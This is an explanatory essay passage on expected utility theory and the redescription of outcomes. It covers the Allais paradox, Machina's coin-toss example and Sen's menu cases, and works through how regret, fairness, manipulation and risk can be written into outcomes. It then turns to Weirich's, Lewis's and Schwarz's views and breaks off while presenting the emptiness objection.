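# Preferences about One's Own Situation and the Defence of Expected Utility Theory

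## What expected utility theory demands and the choices that seem to break it

Expected utility theory is decision theory's standard account of how a rational agent ranks her options when she is unsure what they will lead to. She assigns each possible result a number for how much she wants it, multiplies that number by the result's probability, adds up the products, and prefers the option with the highest total. But some people also care about how they got a result, what they turned down to get it, or whether the procedure was fair. Their choices can look entirely sensible and still break the theory's rules, at least when the results are described only in terms of money or goods. An obvious defence is to include the missing circumstances in the descriptions of the results. Decision theorists have argued for more than half a century over whether this saves the theory or makes it trivial.

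### Preferences, prospects and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "prefer A to B" to mean taking A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy than B. Many economists use "preference" to mean only what the agent chooses or is disposed to choose, but most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. An agent who finds A and B equally desirable is indifferent between them.

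The agent compares options, which are the things she could do. What an option leads to may depend on the state of the world, meaning features of the world that she does not control and may not know about. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk faces two possible states, rain and no rain. If she leaves the umbrella at home, she gets a very comfortable stroll in dry weather and a miserable wet one in rain. If she carries it, she gets a fairly comfortable stroll either way. An outcome is what the agent ends up with from a given option in a given state. A prospect is an option whose outcome is uncertain. It can be written as an assignment of outcomes to states, as with the umbrella, or as a set of outcomes with their probabilities, which decision theorists usually call a lottery.

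Utility is the number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome compared with the others. If a prospect yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple example. A lottery pays £1,000 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. For a certain agent, £0 has utility 0, £100 has utility 1 and £1,000 has utility 4. The expected utility of the lottery is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. That is less than the utility of £100, so she should take a sure £100 over the lottery, even though the lottery pays £200 on average. Expected utility theory is therefore compatible with ordinary caution about money. An extra pound may matter less to her the more she already has, and that is enough to explain her choice in this case.

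The utility numbers come from preferences over lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would do just as well. But this procedure assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, and somebody might reasonably ask why she should.

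### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered that question in an appendix to the 1947 edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behaviour*. Their strategy was to start from conditions on preferences, with no mention of utility at all, and to prove that anyone who meets the conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility. The usual modern version has four conditions, or axioms. (Independence, the one that matters most below, took its now familiar form only in the work of their successors, as Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out.)

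Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Together they guarantee a single ranking of her options from best to worst. Critics doubt that rationality requires completeness, because a sensible person might be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to the age of sixty. Transitivity has firmer support, partly because an agent who violates it seems vulnerable to a money pump, a series of offers, known in advance, through which she pays for something she could have kept for free.

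Continuity requires that, for any bad, middling and good outcome, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between the middling outcome and a gamble on the other two. It follows that no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. People who say that they would never risk death for $10 will still cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death, so they are not the counterexamples they seem to be.

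Under independence, a preference between two prospects does not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. If the agent prefers p to q, then for any third prospect r, she also prefers a 30% chance of p, with r otherwise, to a 30% chance of q, with r otherwise. The idea is that she faces the same chance of r either way, so r gives her no reason to favour one mixture over the other.

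Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof also assumes that she has preferences over a very large set of lotteries, including every mixture of lotteries in the set, and that she treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. An agent who satisfies the axioms has preferences exactly as if she calculated expected utilities, but she need not actually calculate them.

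The theorem implies that if all four axioms are requirements of rationality, then so is maximising expected utility. But if somebody can describe a reasonable pattern of preference that no utility function fits, then at least one of the axioms or background assumptions is not a requirement of rationality.

Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to prospects without stated probabilities. He derived both an agent's utilities and her probabilities from her preferences over assignments of outcomes to states. In his system, the sure-thing principle takes the place of independence. Under this principle, states in which two options give the same outcome do not affect the preference between them. For example, if two options have the same outcome when it rains, changing that outcome in the same way for both should not change the agent's preference between them.

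Independence and the sure-thing principle sound alike, and participants at the conferences of the time often confused them, but they are distinct. Independence applies to lotteries, which attach probabilities directly to outcomes without involving states, whereas the sure-thing principle applies to states and involves no given probabilities. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, add that independence is roughly the more demanding of the two, so rescuing the sure-thing principle from a counterexample is not enough to rescue independence.

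### Allais and the hundred balls

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample in 1953. He stated it with lotteries, but later writers commonly use an urn with 100 numbered balls, from which someone draws one at random. The prizes below are in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
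| P2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses first between P1 and Q1, then between P2 and Q2. Allais thought that a very prudent person would take P1, because it guarantees a large gain and Q1 does not. In the second choice, neither option guarantees a gain, and the chances of winning are nearly the same, 11% for P2 and 10% for Q2. Q2's prize is much larger, so the same person may well take Q2.

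No assignment of utilities to sums of money allows both choices. Writing out the expected utilities and cancelling what appears on both sides gives:

P1 over Q1: u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(100), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Q2 over P2: 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

The second line contradicts the first whatever the shape of u. The declining value of money therefore can't reconcile these choices with expected utility theory, although it did so for the agent with the sure £100.

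As the table describes them, the choices break the sure-thing principle. P1 and Q1 give the same amount on balls 12–100, and so do P2 and Q2. Without the last column, the first pair is identical to the second, so the principle requires the agent to choose P in both pairs or Q in both.

Rewriting the options as mixtures of lotteries shows how the choices conflict with independence. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of 0. P1 is then an 11% chance of 100 mixed with an 89% chance of 100, and Q1 is an 11% chance of L mixed with the same 89% chance of 100. P2 and Q2 are the same except that the remaining 89% is a chance of 0. Independence therefore requires the agent to prefer P1 to Q1, and P2 to Q2, exactly when she prefers 100 for certain to L, so she cannot prefer P1 to Q1 but Q2 to P2. This restatement relies on the assumption about lotteries over lotteries, and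 Mongin notes that it is logically possible to blame that assumption instead, though most decision theorists have blamed independence.

Psychologists and economists later turned the case into an experiment. In five studies published between 1968 and 1979, between 27% and 61% of the answers violated expected utility theory, mostly in Allais's direction, P1 with Q2. Allais meant the case to show that a rational person need not obey the theory, though textbooks now tend to present it as evidence of how people actually behave. Mongin went through the proceedings of the Paris conference of May 1952, where Allais faced the theory's American defenders, and found that almost nobody there was prepared to defend the theory as a description of real behaviour. Paul Samuelson, one of its most energetic supporters, called it "rather insignificant" for that purpose. The dispute was over whether a rational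 person must obey the theory. Neither a low rate of violations nor a high one would settle that question, since even a high rate could reflect mistakes, like those many people make in arithmetic.

### A mother with one treat

One might suspect that the agent in Allais's case is too attracted to certainty. It is harder to suspect this of the mother in an example by the economist Mark Machina. She has a single treat, and she can give it to her daughter Abbie, give it to her son Ben, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. She prefers tossing the coin to simply giving the treat to either child, because the coin is fairer.

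If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", the expected utility of flipping the coin is halfway between their utilities. An average cannot be higher than both numbers being averaged, so no utilities fit her preferences.

The axiom that fails is independence again. Say that she likes giving the treat to Ben at least as much as giving it to Abbie. Mix each of these, half and half, with giving it to Ben. The first mixture is just Ben for certain and the second is the coin toss, so by independence Ben for certain should be at least as good as the coin toss. She thinks that it is worse. (If she leans towards Abbie, swap the names.)

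She also violates the sure-thing principle if she would be equally happy with a reversed toss, which gives Ben the treat on heads and Abbie the treat on tails. She prefers the original toss to simply giving Ben the treat, and both options give it to Ben on tails. If both instead gave it to Abbie on tails, the original toss would become "Abbie either way", and "Ben either way" would become the reversed toss. By the sure-thing principle, she should then prefer "Abbie either way" to the reversed toss, but she prefers the reversed toss. It would be strange for a theory of rationality to require her to stop caring about fairness.

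### Sen's guest and Sen's visitor

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave examples that don't involve probabilities. In the first, a polite guest wants as much cake as she can get without taking the largest slice. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. In the second, an acquaintance invites someone to his home for tea, and she prefers going to staying away. When he mentions that she could also have cocaine, she stays away.

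A menu is the set of options available in one choice. Both agents violate a condition that relates choices from different menus: if an agent picks an option from a menu, and some of the other options are then removed, she should still pick it. Decision theorists call this Chernoff's condition, the contraction property or property α. The guest picks the medium slice out of three but rejects it when the large slice is removed. The visitor picks staying away out of three options but rejects it when cocaine is not offered.

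The problem here does not involve any axiom about risk. Baccelli and Mongin explain that breaking this condition is a more basic failure than breaking transitivity, because there is then no preference relation that the agent could be maximising, and so nothing for transitivity to apply to. In the slices example, a single ranking would have to put medium above small to explain the first choice and small above medium to explain the second.

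The resemblance between the two cases is partly superficial. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate them by asking whether one can state what the agent cares about without mentioning the menu. One can for the visitor, who does not want to spend an evening with someone who uses drugs and only learned about her host from the menu. Similarly, in an older example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner who can have fish or steak orders fish, then hears that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, concludes that the restaurant must be good, and switches to steak. The guest, by contrast, learns nothing about the medium slice when the large one appears. Her rule is to leave the largest slice, and which slice is the largest depends on what else is on the plate. Her case is harder because a change in her beliefs about the facts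 cannot explain her choices.

Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) argued more generally that one cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent by looking at the choices alone, because consistency depends on the agent's objectives, values or norms. Someone who took the medium slice and then the small one with no thought of manners would make the same choices as the polite guest, but might just be muddled.

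### Where the fault might lie

All of these verdicts depend on coarse outcomes, which list only money or goods: sums in francs, a treat for one child or the other, a slice of a certain size, tea. When outcomes are described this way, each agent breaks a rule that looks compelling in the abstract, but has a reason that many people would accept.

Savage and Raiffa defended expected utility theory against Allais, which means treating his prudent chooser as someone who has made a mistake and ought to correct it. That reply is much harder to accept in the case of Machina's mother. Allais concluded instead that the theory demands more than rationality does. A third possibility is that the agents have broken no rule, because the tables left out something they cared about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recommends first checking whether the outcomes specify everything that matters to the agent.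 The mother's list records who gets the treat but omits how that child came to get it. Neumann (2007) similarly suggests in *Choosing and Describing* that the guest choosing cake might really be choosing "the next-to-largest slice" both times.

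## How the circumstances of a choice are written into its outcome

Calling the polite guest's choice "the next-to-largest slice" removes the conflict because the medium slice then counts as two different outcomes. It is the next-to-largest slice when there is a large one on the plate, and the largest when there isn't. Decision theorists call this redescription, or sometimes reindividuation. It splits one outcome into two or more that differ in a circumstance of choice, meaning a fact about how the outcome came about or what else was on offer.

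### Splitting an outcome

The first step is to find a coarse outcome that the person seems to value differently in different options. If Machina's mother leans slightly towards Ben, "Ben gets the treat" is one, since she likes it better when the coin picks him than when she does. The circumstance that differs is whether a fair procedure decided the matter. Writing that circumstance into the outcome splits "Ben gets the treat" into "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him" and "Ben gets the treat through a fair toss". The outcome "Abbie gets the treat" splits in the same way.

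The four outcomes can now be given utilities, for example 0 if the mother picks Abbie, 1 if she picks Ben, 2 if Abbie is chosen by coin toss and 3 if Ben is. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, which is higher than both 0 and 1, as her preferences require. This is possible because the toss's expected utility is no longer an average of the utilities of picking Abbie and picking Ben directly.

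*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* justifies the splitting by taking a broad view of what can matter to an agent, including bodily cravings, moral commitments and her image of the kind of person she wants to be. Suppose someone cares only about being free from pain and being admired. The book gives the four possible outcomes utilities of 5 (no pain, admired), 1 (pain, admired), 0 (no pain, not admired) and −5 (pain, not admired). "Pain" alone would be too coarse a description of an outcome, because how bad pain is for her depends on whether she is also admired. Admiration is worth 5 units when she is free from pain and 6 when she is in pain, so a circumstance need not change utility by the same amount in every outcome.

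The same method can handle the case of Emily, a shopper who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one and buys the red one more or less at random. Somebody then offers her £1 to swap, and she declines. If her outcomes list only mugs and money, her choices make no sense. Either she liked the red mug better, in which case she shouldn't have been undecided, or she likes them equally and should take the pound. But we can split "having the blue mug" according to whether she gave up a red one to get it. Psychologists disagree about why people behave like Emily. Some think giving up a possession feels like a loss, and others think people treat their possessions as part of who they are. The description of the outcome can include either explanation.

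### A rigged offer

Suppose that an agent can accept £20 out of £100, with the other £80 going to a stranger. If she refuses, neither of them gets anything. She accepts when she knows that the roll of a die set the split. But when she knows that the stranger rigged the offer to exploit her, she refuses. (The example is invented, though experimenters have compared how people respond to unfair offers from human and random sources.)

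Money alone cannot explain both choices. Accepting the offer set by the die requires u(£20) to be greater than u(£0), and refusing the rigged offer requires the reverse. A dislike of unequal shares doesn't explain them either, because the stranger would get £80 in both cases.

The two outcomes differ in whether she has gone along with an attempt to manipulate her. Suppose refusing gives her a utility of 0, and accepting gives her a utility equal to the number of pounds she receives, minus m if the offer is manipulative. The outcome "£20" then splits into "£20 from an honest offer", with utility 20, and "£20 from a manipulative offer", with utility 20 − m. She accepts the honest offer, and she refuses the manipulative one if m is greater than 20.

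She has a reason to refuse only if she dislikes going along with the scheme, because m then lowers only the value of accepting. If she minded simply being a target, she would lose m whether or not she took the money. Accepting would be worth 20 − m and refusing would be worth −m, so she would do better to accept.

Now suppose that she doesn't know where the offer came from, and thinks that there is a probability p that the stranger rigged it. Her expected utility from accepting is

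(1 − p) × 20 + p × (20 − m) = 20 − pm.

She should accept if p is below 20/m. If m is 50, for example, she should accept as long as the probability of manipulation is below 40%.

This limits what else she can choose. If she accepts when the probability is 0.5, 20 − 0.5m must be greater than 0, so m is below 40. At a probability of 0.3, accepting is then worth more than 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 8, so she must accept there too. If she also refuses when she is sure of the manipulation, m lies between 20 and 40, so at a probability of 0.3 she must accept any offer of £12 or more and refuse any offer of £6 or less.

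These predictions depend on m being the same across all the offers. If m could be different for every sum of money and every probability, we could not use her choice about one offer to predict her choice about the next.

Disliking manipulation is also different from having desires that manipulation produced. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person in an abusive relationship who does things that hurt or degrade her because she strongly wants to please her partner. We can include a desire in a utility function without endorsing it, so her choices may fit her utilities perfectly even though the fault arguably lies in what she has come to want.

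### Regret in Allais's choices

In Allais's table of 100 balls, Q1 and Q2 both pay nothing if ball 11 comes up. An agent who chose Q1 gave up a sure gain, whereas one who chose Q2 was likely to get nothing from P2 as well. Baccelli and Mongin set out the usual redescription, which changes the 0 on ball 11 to "0 with regret" for Q1 and "0 without regret" for Q2. They trace this response to Howard Raiffa, who described it in 1968 without meaning to endorse it. Once Q1 and Q2 have different outcomes on ball 11, the sure-thing principle no longer requires the agent to choose the same way in both pairs.

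To see how much regret she needs, let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = k, and let regret lower the utility of getting 0 in Q1 by r.

Q2 over P2: 0.10k > 0.11, so k > 1.1.

P1 over Q1: 1 > 0.10k + 0.89 − 0.01r, so r > 10k − 11.

If k is 2, so that 500 million francs is worth twice as much to her as 100 million, r has to be greater than 9. Her regret would have to matter more than nine times as much to her as the difference between winning 100 million francs and winning nothing. It has to be this strong because she would feel it on only one ball in a hundred, and it has to outweigh the better prize on ten others. But if k is 1.15, r only has to be greater than 0.5.

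So the regret explanation is fairly believable if someone sees little difference between 100 and 500 million francs, but hard to believe if she sees a lot. One could estimate k by asking her what chance of winning 500 million she finds as good as an 11% chance of 100 million, since getting nothing from either gamble should cause little regret. An answer of about 9.6% means k is about 1.15, while 5.5% means k is 2 and regret is probably not the whole explanation. Baccelli and Mongin also object that the redescription is incomplete because it records regret only on ball 11.

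*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) includes regret more systematically. In its framework, utility can depend both on what the chosen option yields and on what the other options would have yielded. "Nothing, when the other lottery would have paid $3,000" is then a different outcome from "nothing, when the other lottery would also have paid nothing".

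They apply this to a version of Allais's problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in 1979. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the same as the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so no utilities for money alone fit both choices. Koch and colleagues use a formula from David Bell's work on regret. If the agent receives x dollars and the other lottery would have paid y, her utility is

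x + 1 − e^(−λ(x − y)),

where λ is a positive number that sets how strongly she reacts. When she did better than she would have with the other lottery, the extra term adds at most 1. When she did worse, it subtracts an amount that grows very quickly with the size of the gap.

Koch and colleagues report that, if the two lotteries are independent, any λ of at least 0.003 produces both of the majority's choices. With λ at 0.003, getting nothing when the other lottery paid $3,000 feels as bad as losing another $8,100. But the formula also produces both choices with λ at 0.0024, which lowers that figure to about $1,300. This is easier to believe, although at that value missing out on $4,000 still feels as bad as losing nearly $15,000.

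### The circumstances people cite

Regret is one of several feelings that can make the same result better or worse. *Decision affect theory* (1997), an account of how people feel about the results of gambles, repeats an example from Kahneman and Tversky. The winning number in a lottery is 865304. John's ticket is 361204, Mary's is 965304 and Peter's is 865305. All three have lost, but most people agree that Peter is the most upset. Peter may feel only frustration at his bad luck. In *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson take regret to involve knowing that one could have acted differently and that things would then have gone better. In their example, someone chooses an exciting but insecure job over a duller, safer one. If she ends up unemployed, she has to deal with regret as well as the usual troubles of being out of work.

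Fairness is a property of the procedure, so it can matter even if it doesn't change how anyone feels. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a hospital that has one kidney and two patients with equal need and an equal right to treatment. One patient gets the kidney, and the other dies and can no longer feel anything about how the choice was made. Most people would still think this outcome less bad if the hospital had held a fair lottery than if it had just given the kidney to one of them, because the patient who died would have had a chance.

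People also care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Koch and colleagues consider a doctor choosing between an experimental drug and the standard treatment. A patient might die from the drug when the standard treatment would have saved him, or die under the standard treatment when the drug would have saved him. A doctor who takes "do no harm" seriously may think causing a death with the drug is worse than failing to prevent one.

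Weighting deaths in this way can have absurd results. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine a choice between two rounds of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and one with a 1/7 chance. Suppose surviving the safer round when the other would have been fatal counts half as much as surviving the more dangerous round when the safer one would have been fatal. If the rounds are independent, the chance that only the safer one is survivable is 1/7, and the chance that only the more dangerous one is survivable is 5/42. Half of 1/7 is 3/42, which is less than 5/42, so the more dangerous round has the higher expected utility.

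Koch and colleagues reply with a case that has the same numbers but a different story. A judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail, and bail slightly lowers the average chance of another arrest. But bail would itself cause some people to be arrested again, and a judge might reasonably give extra weight to harm that the state causes. The reply is fair, but both rankings maximise expected utility once the outcomes include what would have happened otherwise, so the case for preferring one has to come from the situation.

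Risk can count as a circumstance too. Bradley and Stefánsson cite Paul Weirich, who argued in 1986 that an option's risk is one of its consequences. Another person's intentions can also count, as in the rigged offer, where the agent minds taking £20 from someone who set out to exploit her but does not mind taking it as the result of a die roll.

Bradley and Stefánsson warn against adding a label such as "fair" to an outcome without explaining what makes it fair. Their own explanation is that the patient who died would have received the kidney if the random event had gone the other way. They explain regret similarly, by the fact that the agent who gets nothing would have got a prize if she had chosen the other option. This gives the two cases a common structure, although they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why unrealised possibilities should matter morally, or why people care about them.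 This approach is also less obviously useful for the rigged offer, because a die and a schemer could present the agent with the same alternatives and she would still object only to the schemer.

### Minding the feeling and minding the fact

The word "regret" in a redescribed outcome suggests that the agent is trying to avoid a bad feeling. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* tests this by moving Allais's choices to the end of the agent's life. Someone will draw the ball after her death, and her children will get the money without learning how the draw worked, so nobody will feel regret or frustration. But if she likes predictable outcomes, she might still prefer P1 to Q1 and Q2 to P2.

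The book therefore suggests a different label, such as "0, having incurred an avoidable risk". If she picks Q1, it remains true after she dies that she took a risk when a safe option was available. The label does not apply to Q2, because P2 isn't safe either.

With this label, a mild dislike of avoidable risk would also be enough for her to prefer P1. She takes an avoidable risk by choosing Q1 whichever ball comes up, so the utility she loses by taking it, c, is subtracted from all of Q1's outcomes, including those in which she wins. The expected utility of Q1 is then 0.10k + 0.89 − c, and she prefers P1 as long as c is greater than 0.10k − 0.11. If k is 2, c only has to exceed 0.09, whereas the regret penalty r had to exceed 9. The threshold is a hundred times lower because she is certain to lose c, while the regret penalty applied to only one ball in a hundred.

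The same distinction applies to manipulation. Suppose that m is 30 and the probability that the stranger rigged the offer is 0.8. If the agent minds being manipulated itself, accepting is worth 20 − 0.8 × 30 = −4, so she refuses even if she knows that she will never find out. But if she minds only the feeling of discovering it, and suspicion doesn't trouble her, accepting is worth 20 when she is guaranteed never to find out. With an even chance of finding out about any manipulation, accepting is worth 20 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 8, so she still accepts.

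She can also feel manipulated when she wasn't, for instance if someone convinces her that an honest offer was a trick. People who mind both being manipulated and feeling manipulated need four outcomes in place of "£20", depending on whether the stranger manipulated them and whether they come to believe that he did.

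## The view that an outcome includes whatever the agent cares about

Four outcomes are enough for someone who minds both being manipulated and feeling manipulated, but other people might also care who the manipulator was, or whether anybody was watching. On the most permissive view of redescription, anything that matters to the agent belongs in the outcome, however odd or petty. The philosopher Paul Weirich has defended a view of this kind since the 1980s. In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, he takes an option's outcome to be the entire possible world (a complete way for things to be) that would result from choosing it. The outcome of a gamble then includes the money the agent wins or loses, the risk she took, any regret she feels afterwards, and everything else that would be the case.

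### Why leave nothing out

Weirich argues that if an expected utility calculation omits something the agent cares about, the result is an unreliable guide to how much she wants the option. A derivation in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes it clear where such a calculation goes wrong. It starts from a principle of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, under which the utility of an act A is an average of the utilities of doing A in each state:

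U(A) = Cr(S₁ given A) × U(A and S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ given A) × U(A and Sₙ).

Here Cr is the agent's degree of belief. Two substitutions turn the right-hand side into the ordinary formula for expected utility. If the states are independent of what she does, we can replace "S₁ given A" with S₁. And if the outcome O₁ includes everything she cares about when she does A in S₁, we can replace U(A and S₁) with U(O₁). The same goes for the other states. The expected utility of A then equals its utility, so maximising expected utility means choosing an act she wants at least as much as any other.

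Machina's mother cares about fairness, so she values "the coin decides, and it lands tails" differently from "Ben gets the treat" in general. Substituting the utility of one for that of the other gives the wrong total. On this account, her original table was incorrect, and correcting it requires no special justification.

The derivation won't persuade everyone, because Jeffrey's principle already assumes that desires are averaged by probability. Someone who thinks a rational agent may give extra weight to the worst case will reject the principle. But the derivation explains why anyone who accepts the averaging should want outcomes to include everything that matters to the agent.

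Weirich also compares his approach with the alternative of keeping outcomes narrow and changing the rule for choosing. He uses a simplified version of Daniel Ellsberg's famous puzzle. Two urns each contain 100 balls, all of them red or green. The first urn has 50 of each colour, and the agent knows nothing about the mix in the second. Most people would rather bet $100 on drawing red from the first urn than from the second, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on green. If only the money counts, no probabilities fit both preferences. Red and green would each have to be more likely from the first urn than from the second, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1 for each urn.

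Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin explained these choices with a new rule. Roughly, the agent considers all the probabilities she has good enough reason to take seriously, works out an option's expected utility under each, and judges the option by the lowest figure. If she thinks the chance of red from the second urn could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, she treats a bet on either colour there as if it had a 0.3 chance of winning.

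Weirich keeps the rule of maximising expected utility but lowers the utility of every outcome of betting on the second urn, because the agent dislikes the risk of betting in ignorance. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, a bet on the first urn has an expected utility of 0.5. If the dislike lowers the utility of each outcome by d, a bet on the second urn has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5 × (0 − d) = 0.5 − d. This holds whichever colour she picks, so she prefers the first urn both times if d is greater than 0.

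He objects that one change to the rule won't be enough. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule covers risks that come from unreliable probabilities, but not the risks in Allais's problem, where the agent knows all the probabilities. Regret would need a further rule, and the rules for risk and regret might conflict. If the outcome includes both kinds of risk as well as regret, a single rule can handle them all.

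Gärdenfors and Sahlin tell the agent how cautious to be, whereas Weirich leaves d up to her. It could even be negative, if she likes betting in ignorance. Weirich accepts this because he thinks that maximising expected utility belongs to a theory of how to pursue one's aims, and that rules about which attitudes to risk are reasonable belong to a different theory, in which little is settled.

Including risk also raises a problem of circularity, because how risky a gamble is depends on how good or bad its outcomes are, and those outcomes now include the risk. Weirich answers that the judgements of the risk and of the outcomes normally settle down together. For example, suppose a gamble's worst result would have a utility of −1 apart from the risk, and the agent subtracts half the amount by which the worst result falls below zero. Subtracting 0.5 gives −1.5, so she should have subtracted 0.75,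 and so on until the figure settles at −2. But if she subtracts twice the shortfall, the figure goes from −1 to −3 to −7 and never settles. Weirich concedes that some cases are like this, and that the option then has no definite utility.

He also concedes that complete outcomes are hard to evaluate in practice, but thinks that firm foundations matter more to decision theory than convenient rules of thumb. He compares the situation to that of the law of excluded middle, which seems doubtful for vague sentences. Logicians can keep the law by applying it only to sentences that are definitely true or false, even though this doesn't help anyone identify those sentences.

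### Where the splitting stops

A possible world contains far more detail than anybody cares about. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours an idea that David Lewis used in 1981. Lewis took an outcome to be a proposition that settles everything the agent values, so that she considers any two possible worlds in which it is true equally good.

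If the mother cares only about who gets the treat and whether the procedure was fair, "Ben gets the treat through a fair toss" is an outcome in Lewis's sense, but "Ben gets the treat" is not, because she prefers some of the worlds where it is true to others. We could split the fair toss further by whether it was raining in Lisbon, but both halves would have the same utility and the calculation wouldn't change. So we should keep splitting until none of the remaining differences matter to her. What matters depends on the agent, and if she did care about the weather in Lisbon, the outcome would have to include it.

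Possible worlds also include the past and the future, so this approach gives utilities to entire histories. Nobody ever chooses between two complete histories, and most people could rank two only by working out what they think of the particular events in each. The approach can still apply to ordinary decisions, because "she gets $100" can stand for an enormous set of histories that differ only in ways she doesn't care about, such as how many leaves a certain oak tree had in 1350. Ranking that set above the set in which she gets $10 is no harder than preferring $100 to $10.

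Histories are also useful for describing preferences that depend on time. For example, someone might like to be in the city on weekdays and in the country at weekends, and so buy a train ticket every Friday and every Monday. She prefers a history with the travelling to one in which she stays put and saves the fare. If outcomes listed only places, she would seem to prefer the country to the city and the city to the country, and to keep paying to end up where she started. The drawback of using histories is that we could attribute a preference for a history with the travelling to anyone who keeps paying to end up where they started, including someone who is merely confused.

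### Two meanings of "utility"

Schwarz thinks the disagreement over redescription is largely verbal, because economists and philosophers mean different things by "utility". Economists want to derive regularities in consumer behaviour, such as the law of demand, which says that people generally buy less of something when its price goes up. To do so, they assume that utility depends on which goods a person has, regardless of how she got them. This can be a useful approximation even though people care about other things too.

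Schwarz says that philosophers mostly want a general theory of how to pursue one's goals given one's information. Their utility function represents everything the agent ultimately cares about, with no limit on what that can be. We can't use the resulting theory to predict what consumers or anyone else will do until we add information about what people believe and want. Schwarz thinks this is how it should be, because for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and behaving that way is obviously a good means to her goal.

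Schwarz also rejects the idea that a list of goods is the correct description of an outcome by default and that anything else is a redescription. Every model has to divide up outcomes somehow. Listing only sums of money in Allais's case is already a decision about what to leave out, and he sees no obvious reason to think such a list represents what the agent will end up with.

This view separates faults in what people want from faults in how they pursue it. Suppose someone prefers a mug made on a Tuesday to an identical one made on a Wednesday, for no reason at all, and pays an extra pound for it. We may well think the preference is irrational, but given that she has it, paying the pound is a sensible way to get what she wants. Schwarz would therefore give the Tuesday mug a higher utility and direct any criticism at the desire. John Broome, by contrast, would treat the mugs as different outcomes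 only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other.

The disciplines are less sharply divided than this suggests. *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, a paper in game theory, considers a player whose preferences depend on whether someone else, Barbara, would have shouted at him in a situation that never arises. If consequences include only what people actually do, he cares about something other than consequences. The paper suggests counting what Barbara would have done as part of the consequences.

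The diagnosis also fits Allais's original dispute rather badly. Allais and his opponents were arguing about what a rational person must do, so neither side had to make utility depend only on goods to preserve the law of demand. Both sides assumed that expected utility theory rules out some choices.

### Three ways to fit any behaviour

Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that the flexibility of the regret defence had a drawback. In a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, he wrote that "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky made a broader complaint in 1975. He argued that if there are no constraints on how we interpret outcomes, we can always interpret them so that someone's choices satisfy the axioms, but then "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". This is the emptiness objection. Three simple constructions prove that any pattern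 of choice can fit the theory if outcomes can include anything.

One construction includes the menu in each outcome. Anyone who picks exactly one option from every menu, by any rule at all, then maximises utility. For each menu S and each option x on it, the construction assigns the outcome "x, chosen from S" a utility of 1 if she picks x from S and 0 otherwise, so her choice always has the highest utility on the menu.

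For example, suppose she picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. "An apple, when the alternative was a banana" has a utility of 1, but "an apple, when the alternative was a cherry" has a utility of 0. The apple she took and the apple she turned down are different outcomes, so her preferences no longer form a cycle.

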